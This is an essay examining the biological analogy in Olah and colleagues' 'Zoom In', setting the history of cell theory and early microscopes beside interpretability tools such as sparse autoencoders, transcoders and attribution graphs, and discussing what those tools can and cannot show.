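# Microscopes, cell theory and neural networks: the biological analogy in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits"

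## What "Zoom In" claims and how it uses the history of biology

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* is an essay on how to study artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published it on March 10, 2020, in the online machine-learning journal Distill. People often call a trained network a black box because it gives good answers and its makers cannot say how. *Zoom In* proposes examining the network's parts one by one, down to single connections, an approach modelled on the history of biology, above all the discovery of cells. Research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their connections is now called mechanistic interpretability.

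"Zoom In" relies heavily on the comparison with biology. It uses the comparison to argue that a field studying the inside of neural networks is possible, and it models its main claims on a well-known statement about cells. How much the comparison can support depends on what happened in biology and on what researchers have since found inside networks.

### Inside a vision network

Nearly all the essay's examples come from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It learned the task from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes about a hundred kinds of dog.

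Such a network consists of many small computing units, its neurons, which sit in layers. For any given photograph each neuron produces one number, its activation. To get that number, the neuron takes the activations x₁, x₂, … of the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

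The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's answers fit the labels. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, the network's makers can see every weight without knowing what any of them is for. In InceptionV1, each neuron also scans the whole image, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights (five by five, for instance), one for each relative position.

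### Two sets of three claims

The German physiologist Theodor Schwann gave one of the earliest statements of cell theory in a book published in 1839. Olah and colleagues list three claims under his name, then three of their own in the same format.

| | Claims about cells, under Schwann's name | The authors' claims about neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The cell is the unit of structure, physiology, and organization in living things." | Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions. |
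| 2 | The cell has a "dual existence", as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms. | Weights connect features into circuits. |
| 3 | Cells arise by free cell formation, much as crystals do. | "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." |

The authors never argue that the rows match, and below the top row they match only loosely. Three dates help in following the biological side:

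- **1665.** Robert Hooke publishes *Micrographia*, a book of drawings made with a microscope. He gives the name "cells" to the tiny cavities in cork, which he describes, in a passage that *The Cell in Development and Inheritance* (1900) reprints, as "little boxes or cells distinct from one another".
- **1839.** Schwann extends to animals what the botanist Matthias Schleiden had argued for plants the year before. Both men believe that a new cell takes shape around a nucleus, out of formless material.
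- **1850s.** Robert Remak shows that cells arise by the division of other cells, and Rudolf Virchow makes the idea popular, as the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Theory of Cells as Basic Units of Life* (2023) recounts.

Biologists still accept the first two claims in the left-hand column but have rejected the one about crystals, which Olah and colleagues call "horribly wrong".

The essay's glossary defines a feature as a "scalar function of the input", a rule that assigns one number to each photograph. "Zoom In" focuses on features that are directions in a layer. If the layer's n neurons have activations a = (a₁, …, aₙ), a direction is another list of n numbers, v, and the value of the feature is the weighted sum v·a = v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ. If v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, the feature is a single neuron.

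Any list of numbers defines a direction, so the claim that features are directions would be empty on its own. "Zoom In" also claims that the features of trained networks are typically meaningful, so that each one "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Researchers disagreed about this in 2020. Some thought it almost too obvious to state, while others held that networks work mainly from texture and fine local patterns, and that their colleagues had misread the neurons that seemed to stand for something. "Zoom In" bases its view on thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons, with curve detectors as the most fully studied case.

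A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them in the original network. Many of the circuits in the essay have fewer than a dozen features. Circuits are appealing because researchers can interpret the weights once they know what the features detect. A weight of 0.3 between two unknown neurons is uninformative, but if one neuron detects wheels and the other detects cars, the weight means that a wheel at the position it covers counts as evidence for a car.

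Universality is the claim that the same kinds of features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. "Zoom In" describes its own evidence for this as anecdotal. If universality holds, researchers can hope to compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it fails, the paper argues, the research programme could survive in a reduced form, but researchers would have to pick a few models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year".

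"Zoom In" describes all three claims as deliberately speculative and adds that similar ideas about features and universality existed before. It presents the claims both as facts about networks, which could turn out false, and as advice on how to study them. This makes the claims somewhat hard to refute completely. If a researcher found that features are not the fundamental unit, that would refute the factual claim, but someone else could still reply that thinking in features is useful.

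### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Single neurons would be the most convenient units to study, and many neurons in InceptionV1 do respond to one describable thing. But neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To see whether these share a hidden property, "Zoom In" uses feature visualization, a technique that alters an image step by step until it excites the neuron strongly. The resulting images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that would unite them.

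"Zoom In" calls a neuron like this polysemantic. A neuron that fires for dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because it still responds to a single subject.

Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for reading circuits. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 relations at once, and we can't separate them by looking at the weight alone.

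"Zoom In" finds a clue to why training produces polysemantic neurons in the way InceptionV1 handles cars. One of the network's middle-to-late layers contains a car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than giving it a neuron of its own. The paper calls this superposition. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, the paper concludes that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", meaning that training favours the mixture and the network hasn't simply failed to tell the two apart.

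The likely benefit is economy. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Suppose a layer holds features of strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, … along directions u₁, u₂, u₃, …, each of length 1, so that its activations are a = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + f₃u₃ + …. A later layer that reads along u₁ then gets

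u₁·a = f₁ + f₂(u₁·u₂) + f₃(u₁·u₃) + …

With exact right angles, every term after f₁ is zero. With near right angles, each extra term is small, and it is zero when the other feature is absent from the picture. So as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, the network can store both in the same neurons and still recover each, which leaves neurons free for other uses.

This is why "Zoom In" defines features in terms of directions. A direction across many neurons in that later layer can be the car feature, even though no single neuron is. In 2020 the authors had no general way to find such directions. They hoped that someone would learn to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

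### What the history is for

"Zoom In" opens with episodes in which science "zoomed in". Microscopes showed people cells, and cell biology followed. X-ray crystallography did the same for DNA and molecular biology. The essay argues that these instruments changed what scientists studied: "cellular biology isn't just more careful zoology". It suggests that pictures of what excites a neuron could do for neural networks what the microscope did for biology, and asks whether deep learning has reached "a similar, albeit more modest, transition point". Of the essay's uses of history, this one depends most on the facts, because it works only if networks contain something like cells. The examples are also all successes, since an instrument that led to no new science would leave nothing to cite.

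"Zoom In" also uses Schwann to argue that researchers do well to state their ideas in a strong form, even at the risk of being wrong. He was badly wrong on one point and is still remembered as a founder of cell theory. The advice is sensible whatever networks turn out to be like. It makes being wrong less damaging, but it gives no reason to think that the claims about features and circuits are true.

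"Zoom In" ends by addressing a worry among interpretability researchers that other scientists will find their work too qualitative to take seriously. It answers that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and that microscopes took decades to catch on as scientific tools. It connects this worry to a larger problem. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes fields with no shared framework, where researchers cannot agree on what to study or how to judge the results, and "Zoom In" identifies interpretability as one of them. For example, some researchers wanted to score interpretability methods on a benchmark, while others wanted to try them out on users.

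"Zoom In" treats a neural network as a biologist treats an organism, and makes claims about it that are narrow enough to be proved wrong. According to the paper, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. That test supports the paper's case better than the discovery of cells does, because many qualitative observations have led to nothing.

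### The three claims and Schwann's own book

In a note, Olah and colleagues say that they found their version of Schwann's claims in many biology texts and could not trace its origin. Dan Rhoads's article *A Short History of Cell Biology*, first published in 2007 and since revised, has almost the same three sentences and presents them as Schwann's own conclusions. The reference publisher EBSCO has a similar passage. Rhoads and EBSCO also say that Schwann gave his predecessors no credit, which is untrue. Schwann calls Schleiden's researches "excellent" and names them as the main basis of his own observations on plant cells. Writers have evidently been repeating this material without reading Schwann's book.

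Henry Smith translated it into English in 1847 under a long title, shortened here to *Microscopical Researches*. The ideas in the three-line summary are recognisable in the book, but the emphasis and much of the wording are different.

The summary calls the cell the unit of structure, but what Schwann calls his chief result is about how tissues develop. It is that "there is one universal principle of development for the elementary parts of organisms", namely the formation of cells. Many tissues no longer look cellular when mature, and on his account a muscle fibre begins as a row of cells that later merge. *Of atoms, bricks and cells*, by the historian Ariane Dröscher (2026), distinguishes between saying that an organism is made up of cells and saying that it is made by cells. Schwann was interested in the second, but "unit of structure" conveys only the first. The word "physiology" in the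 summary represents his view better, since he did argue that the power to grow and take in nourishment belongs to each cell and not to the organism as a whole.

The idea that the cell has a "dual existence" can be traced to both Schwann and Schleiden. Schwann writes that each plant cell is "within certain limits, an Individual, an independent Whole", and that these individuals work together to form a larger one. But the phrase is closer to Schleiden's "Each cell leads a double life", from his 1838 paper *Contributions to Phytogenesis*. Smith printed that paper in the same volume as Schwann's book, which may be why the two men's words were mixed up.

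Dröscher reports that Schleiden and Schwann never used the expression "building block". She traces the comparison to later critics such as Herbert Spencer, who likened cell theory to a claim that all houses consist of bricks. She is defending the early cell theorists against a charge of crude reductionism, so her reading of their philosophy is open to argument, but her point about vocabulary does not depend on that reading.

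On free cell formation, the summary combines two claims that Schwann kept separate. He reported as an observation that new cells appear in a "structureless substance" inside or between existing cells. He compared cells to crystals in a separate chapter of theory, where he also discussed their differences at length. Crystals are angular and solid and grow only at the surface, while cells are mostly rounded and hollow and can change the chemistry of the fluid around them. He suggested that a substance able to soak up water might crystallize in the form of cells, but called this a "possible hypothesis" containing much that is "uncertain and paradoxical". He argued that "an hypothesis is never prejudicial so long as we are conscious" of how far to rely on it.

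Schwann had already made the argument for bold conjecture that "Zoom In" makes, and about the same idea for which the paper cites him. The argument applies well to his comparison of cell formation to crystallization, but not to the mistake that Remak corrected, because Schwann thought that he and Schleiden had observed that process and did not present it as a conjecture.

The summary's biggest omission is what Schwann wanted to show in his book, that the varied tissues of animals develop from cells that correspond to plant cells. He examined cartilage, feathers, teeth, muscle and nerve because he thought that any part with a different origin would cast doubt on the agreement he had found in the rest. His claim that one kind of unit recurs across very different organisms is much closer to what Olah and colleagues mean by universality than the claim about crystals that they pair with it in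 their list.

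## The instrument: early microscopes and tools for looking inside networks

"Zoom In" ends with a short history of the microscope. Olah and colleagues write that microscopes "languished for around fifty years" until Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* turned them into a scientific tool. The delay was real, and probably a little longer. According to Florida State University's *Joseph Jackson Lister*, microscopes date from the late sixteenth century, and people mostly treated them as novelties for many years. It is less clear that Hooke's book was the turning point.

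### From Hooke to the globules

Cork is dead tissue, so the boxes Hooke drew in 1665 were empty cell walls, and he had no reason to think that animals contained anything similar. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant who made his own single-lens microscopes, later saw red blood cells and living creatures too small to see with the naked eye. By 1700 the two men had seen several kinds of cell, but nobody had recognised them as the same kind of thing.

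In 1691, Hooke complained that attempts to improve the microscope had failed and that, apart from Leeuwenhoek, people used it only "for diversion and pastime" (quoted in *The Body through the Lens*, Foland's 2014 Oxford thesis on medical microscopy). Several historians accept this picture of decline. Marc Ratcliff disputes it, arguing that eighteenth-century microscopists made important advances but became less visible.

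Foland sides with Ratcliff, partly because experiments with antique microscopes and modern samples showed that some eighteenth-century models were good enough to show bacteria. In the 1780s the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits reported tiny creatures associated with plague, but without a germ theory, the sighting did little to change how doctors explained or treated the disease.

Early microscopists also saw things that weren't there. Giovanni Della Torre of Naples described blood corpuscles as spheres. In the 1770s William Hewson, using the same type of microscope with weaker lenses, found that they were discs.

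The best-known error dates from 1823, when the French naturalist Henri Milne-Edwards described all the main tissues of animals as collections of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, attributes the error to his lenses. A simple lens bends blue light more than red, which puts coloured fringes around details. It also focuses light from its edge and its centre at different points, which blurs the image. Makers reduced the blur by putting a small aperture behind the lens to block the outer rays. But a small aperture also spreads light by diffraction, and Bracegirdle concludes that this produced the globules. In hindsight, it looks suspicious that the globules were the same size in every tissue, since Milne-Edwards viewed them all through the same microscope.

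Joseph Jackson Lister, an English wine merchant, worked out how to avoid these faults at high magnification. Opticians could already make achromatic lenses, which combine two kinds of glass to bring the colours together. Lister found that such a lens has two positions at which the blurring is smallest. If two lenses are placed so that the image formed by the first falls at one of these positions for each lens, the pair magnifies more without adding new errors. He presented the result to the Royal Society in 1830. In 1827, he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin had published observations made with his improved microscope. They saw that muscle consisted of fibres, and they no longer saw the globules.

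Historians disagree about how far poor lenses explain the 174 years between Hooke's picture and Schwann's theory. Bracegirdle treats them as the main obstacle, which fits the dates, since good microscopes were easy to buy by 1840 and Schwann's book came out in 1839. But Foland finds that advances in the instrument did not coincide with discoveries in medicine and anatomy.

One of Bracegirdle's own findings partly supports Foland. The only lens that survives with Lister's 1826 microscope is a weak one, of a design dating from about 1791, yet it clearly shows that muscle is fibrous. Bracegirdle assumes that a stronger lens has gone missing. Even so, a well-made lens of an older type seems to have been enough to refute the globule theory.

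The Society of Apothecaries' *Colours and Shapes The Cell Theory Notes 2020* (2023) adds that cell theory needed ways of cutting, staining and mounting specimens. In the 1820s observers were still teasing fresh tissue apart or squashing it. Better lenses probably mattered most for animal cells, which lack the thick walls of cork cells. But people had been looking at cells for well over a century before a theory made them important. "Zoom In" leaves out this second, much longer delay.

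### How the network tools work

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network. Nothing in a network is therefore too small to see, and interpretability tools are ways of choosing which combinations of these numbers to look at.

**Feature visualisation**, which "Zoom In" used on the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, is the simplest of these tools. At each step, researchers calculate how a small change to each pixel of the image x would alter the neuron's activation, a(x), and change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

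x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the size of the step. Olah and colleagues argue that the method establishes a causal link, since everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. They also checked which real photographs activated the neuron, in case the artificial image was unlike the network's usual inputs. For curve detectors, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and the new circuit behaved much like the original.

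Such checks are necessary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that feature visualisation can produce compelling pictures with only a weak connection to what the network computes.

Researchers have since turned mainly to language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The usual design, the transformer, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position.

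**Sparse autoencoders** are an attempt to undo superposition, the storage of many features across the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a long list of features. Its encoder turns the n activations a into m feature strengths z, where m is often 16 to 64 times n. Its decoder then turns those strengths back into an approximate copy, â:

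z = max(0, Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of this loss over a large amount of text:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in the copy, and the second penalises the use of features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They, or another language model, name each feature after reading the passages that activate it.

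**Attribution graphs** are meant to show how features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built them using a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but reads the input to a layer of neurons and predicts that layer's output. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the model's neurons with these predictions produces a replacement model built from features. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded the most predictable cases.

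For each prompt they then correct the remaining differences. They add "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of it, in which the arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

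and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the most influential ones and researchers group similar features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method, with a transcoder of 30 million features, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The graph suggests that the model partly worked out that the state was Texas and partly relied on having memorised a similar sentence. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", but a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" also bypasses Texas.

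Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, because random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that particular wrong answer.

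Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The error nodes cannot be interpreted, and sometimes they obscure almost all of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell why the model refused.

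The graphs also leave out how attention patterns arise. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

### Artefacts in the new instruments

A tool that found the same things in every network would deserve the same suspicion as a microscope that showed globules in every tissue. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions with random weights, which had learned nothing. Another language model described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about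 as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the patterns may come from the text. A random network still turns a given word into consistent numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. When they gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell to near chance. The features in random networks may therefore reflect real patterns in the text, which the network did not learn.

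Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. When used to edit the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal ones. An autoencoder can therefore score well even when much of what it is supposed to learn is random. The results don't show that autoencoders find nothing, because the trained parts could still learn something useful.

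They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, the most common ones, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

Transcoders can go wrong in another way, by getting the right output through the wrong steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the original network simply takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

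|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on varied data learns these two pieces. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature specific to that input, although the original network processes the input like any other. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so memorising the input reduces the penalty. Olah largely removed the problem, though only in this toy case, by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

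The cross-layer transcoders behind the Dallas graph have a related weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a small network, with weights set by hand, that tests whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table from inputs to answers. Training penalises active features, but letting an active feature write to later layers adds little to the penalty, so training favours shortcuts. In Google's Gemma 2 model, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all the influence on the output to the first two layers, while graphs from single-layer transcoders spread it fairly evenly across layers. The paper calls this indirect evidence,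 since nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma 2.

If cross-layer transcoders tend to drop intermediate steps, the Texas step is more believable, because it appeared despite that tendency and passed a test in the original model. But a graph that shows no intermediate step is weak evidence that the model used none.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that other researchers had already studied. The small language model GPT-2 uses it to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. Goodfire found transcoder features that promote large numbers, but some of the most influential did so largely regardless of the starting year.

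### Lenses and trained tools

Microscopists and interpretability researchers both found artefacts by changing one part of the set-up. Hodgkin and Lister looked at tissue through a better lens. Interpretability researchers have replaced the trained network with a random one, or built a network whose workings they already knew. They can do this quickly and with few resources, which may be why they caught these artefacts within a few years.

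Autoencoders and transcoders are fitted to the model they are supposed to explain, so their faults depend on that model and on the training text. Lister did not have this problem, because a lens is not fitted to its specimen. An optician can measure a lens's faults on a known object and expect the same faults when looking at tissue. Autoencoders and transcoders are also trained to match the model with few active features, so a close match is only weak evidence that they have found the model's own mechanism.

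Interpretability researchers, however, can replace one part of a network and watch what happens to the rest, which no microscopist of Lister's time could do with a living cell. But Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable part of a model, later parts can partly make up for the loss, and that showing a part matters does not show what it does. Predicting the specific new answer a change will produce, as in the Dallas experiment, is a much better test. I would trust a graph that has passed such a test considerably more than Milne-Edwards's readers could have trusted his globules, but I wouldn't give an untested graph that extra trust.

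### Judging the tools by eye or by results

"Zoom In" defends qualitative research by citing the discovery of cells. Olah and Jermyn develop the argument in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), where they say that researchers in a new field, unlike those in a mature one, may not know which quantities to measure and so may measure the wrong thing very precisely. They had made this mistake themselves when a new way of training autoencoders scored better on summary statistics. They realised that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features.

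Olah and Jermyn suggest relying on a "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to have come from chance or from the instrument. Hooke's cells are one of their examples. The standard works well for cork, and it would probably have excluded the globules, which were simple and all alike. It is harder to apply to random networks, because the features found in them can have plenty of structure that comes from the text. Olah and Jermyn warn that structure can come from another source and that researchers have to rule this out. That usually takes a controlled experiment, and closer inspection of the features can't replace it.

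Still, the random-network results undermine the standard scores more than they undermine qualitative research. Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. In trained networks this number tends to rise in later layers, while in random networks most features still respond to only one or a few tokens. The measure came from an informal observation that many features respond to a single token, and Olah and Jermyn think good measurements begin with this kind of observation.

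Other researchers prefer to judge the tools by their practical use. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that the company's interpretability team had moved from "ambitious" attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to a "pragmatic" approach that measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for practical problems in AI safety. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that detect one thing from a model's activations, and described them as boring but effective.

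*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal on the grounds that knowing the mechanism helps researchers choose between explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the pragmatic camp is stuck between understanding the machine and improving the metric, and should commit to one.

The history of the microscope is somewhat encouraging for the ambitious camp. Around 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat helped make tissues the basis of the study of disease, using dissection and chemical tests. He distrusted microscopes and never used one. A practical test at the time might well have favoured his methods, yet by the 1850s microscopes had transformed medicine. But that was almost two centuries after *Micrographia*, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* Nanda wants research that helps with the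 safety of today's models.

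## The unit: cells compared with features and circuits

Even with a perfect instrument, researchers must decide what counts as a single unit. Biologists had good reason to choose the cell, because it has a boundary, can feed and grow by itself, and comes from the division of another cell. These properties are distinct, but they mostly belong to the same objects. The claim that features are the units of neural networks needs similar support from independent tests that find the same boundaries between features.

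### How the definition of a cell changed

Hooke's cells were empty walls, while Schwann's also had a nucleus. In 1861 the German anatomist Max Schultze dropped the wall from the definition and described the cell as a lump of protoplasm, the living material, with a nucleus inside. Over two centuries the meaning of "cell" had shifted from the container to its contents, but cell theory survived because the word still referred to the same objects. A botanist who switched to Schultze's definition would still count the same number of cells in a leaf.

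Some tissues fit none of these definitions well. A skeletal muscle fibre has hundreds of nuclei inside one membrane, and the red blood cells of mammals lose their nucleus as they mature. Nerve tissue caused a longer dispute. Camillo Golgi thought its fibres formed one continuous network, but Santiago Ramón y Cajal used Golgi's staining method and concluded that the tissue consisted of separate cells. They still disagreed when they shared a Nobel Prize in 1906. In the 1950s, electron microscopes showed gaps between the cells, which largely settled the matter in Cajal's favour. It seems a unit can be sound even if experts disagree about its boundaries for decades, provided they can eventually settle the question with a better instrument.

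### The case for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues' best evidence for features is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved edges in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover all orientations. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

Four of the arguments concern what makes a neuron fire. Images built to excite it contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. It responds to artificial curves in the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one detector, that detector gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts.

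The other three arguments concern the neuron's connections. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a method for finding curves. Later neurons use it to detect things like circles and spirals. The last argument is the circuit with hand-set weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared this circuit's detectors with the natural ones and found that they behaved similarly across a range of radii and orientations, although the hand-set ones work less well with colour and texture.

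Together, the arguments that these neurons detect curves are strong evidence because they would fail in different ways. A misleading picture from feature visualisation, for example, wouldn't make the hand-set weights work. Olah and colleagues accept that something else might occasionally excite the neurons, but it would have to be rare or have a weak effect. The larger doubt is whether curve detectors are typical. They are easy to test because researchers can draw a curve at any angle, whereas testing a dog-head detector in the same way requires a 3D model.

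### Reading the curve circuit

The curve detectors also provide a test of the claim about circuits. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights between a simple curve detector and a full one with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with strong positive weights along the line of the curve and zeros or small negative weights around it. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one.

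If the simple detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way counts as evidence against. If its orientation is only slightly different, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. Adding up over all the simple orientations φ and positions p gives the activation of the full detector with orientation θ:

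y(θ) = max(0, Σ w(θ, φ, p) · x(φ, p) + b)

The weights also follow a rule. If both detectors turn through an angle α, the grid turns with them:

w(θ + α, φ + α, p turned by α) ≈ w(θ, φ, p)

One pattern for each difference in angle is therefore enough to describe the whole family. Olah estimates in the rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that this kind of symmetry can make early vision circuits up to fifty times simpler.

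The reading doesn't account for the many smaller weights, which nobody has explained. The grid also combines two steps of the network and leaves out the operation between them, which sets negative totals to zero.

Olah and colleagues propose testing such a reading by predicting the effect of an edit. In a simple case from InceptionV1, separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right inhibit each other, then feed into neurons that respond to both. When Olah removed a detector for right-facing heads, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The claim therefore holds up well for these small circuits.

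### Features that split

The neuron can't serve as a general unit because some neurons are polysemantic, so researchers turned to the features that sparse autoencoders find. But the researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder has, and the features change with that number. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

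Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Their main experiments used eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features each.

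The first experiment moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations improved, the added features carried information it had lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, they duplicated information it already had. Features that pointed in a new direction tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

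Next, they tried to break large features apart by training another autoencoder to rebuild each of 49,152 feature directions from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein was a mixture of science, fame, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so this decomposition is rough.

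The sparsity penalty helps explain the mixtures. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one, so training favours it even though the model has no separate unit for blue squares.

Cells also have parts, so the divisibility of features is not in itself a problem for the analogy. But the parts of the Einstein feature resemble the features of a smaller autoencoder, while the parts of a cell are not smaller cells.Larger autoencoders can also yield more features, but using a stronger microscope doesn't yield more cells in a leaf. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and did not include the largest autoencoders. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing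 a dictionary size to suit the task.

Larger networks seem to do something similar. Many vision networks have neurons that respond to a coarse pattern on one side and a fine pattern on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah reports that some of the largest networks instead have several versions that are more specialised. He considers an evolutionary tree, an ecosystem with more niches and a duplicated genome as biological parallels, and finds that none of them quite fits. Cell division wouldn't fit either, because the networks were trained separately and no feature has actually divided.

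Anthropic's researchers have become more cautious about the comparison. In a 2025 footnote, Lindsey and colleagues write that "the analogy between features and cells shouldn't be taken too literally", because cells are well defined and features are still "fuzzy". Cells were not well defined in 1839 either, but biologists could point to the same cells each time the definition changed. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, get a different list of features when they change the size of the dictionary.

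### Ten features or one curve

The features in some groups may not be separate things. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters it has used, although it receives only tokens. In a dictionary of ten million features, the researchers found ten that track this number. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and so on.

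They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and within them the averages formed a single twisting curve. The ten features mark positions along the curve, and most counts activate two neighbouring features. When the researchers replaced the activations for one count with those for another, it changed whether the model broke the line.

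The curve also makes the next step easier to understand. Attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Described in features, the same operation becomes many connections between pairs of features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

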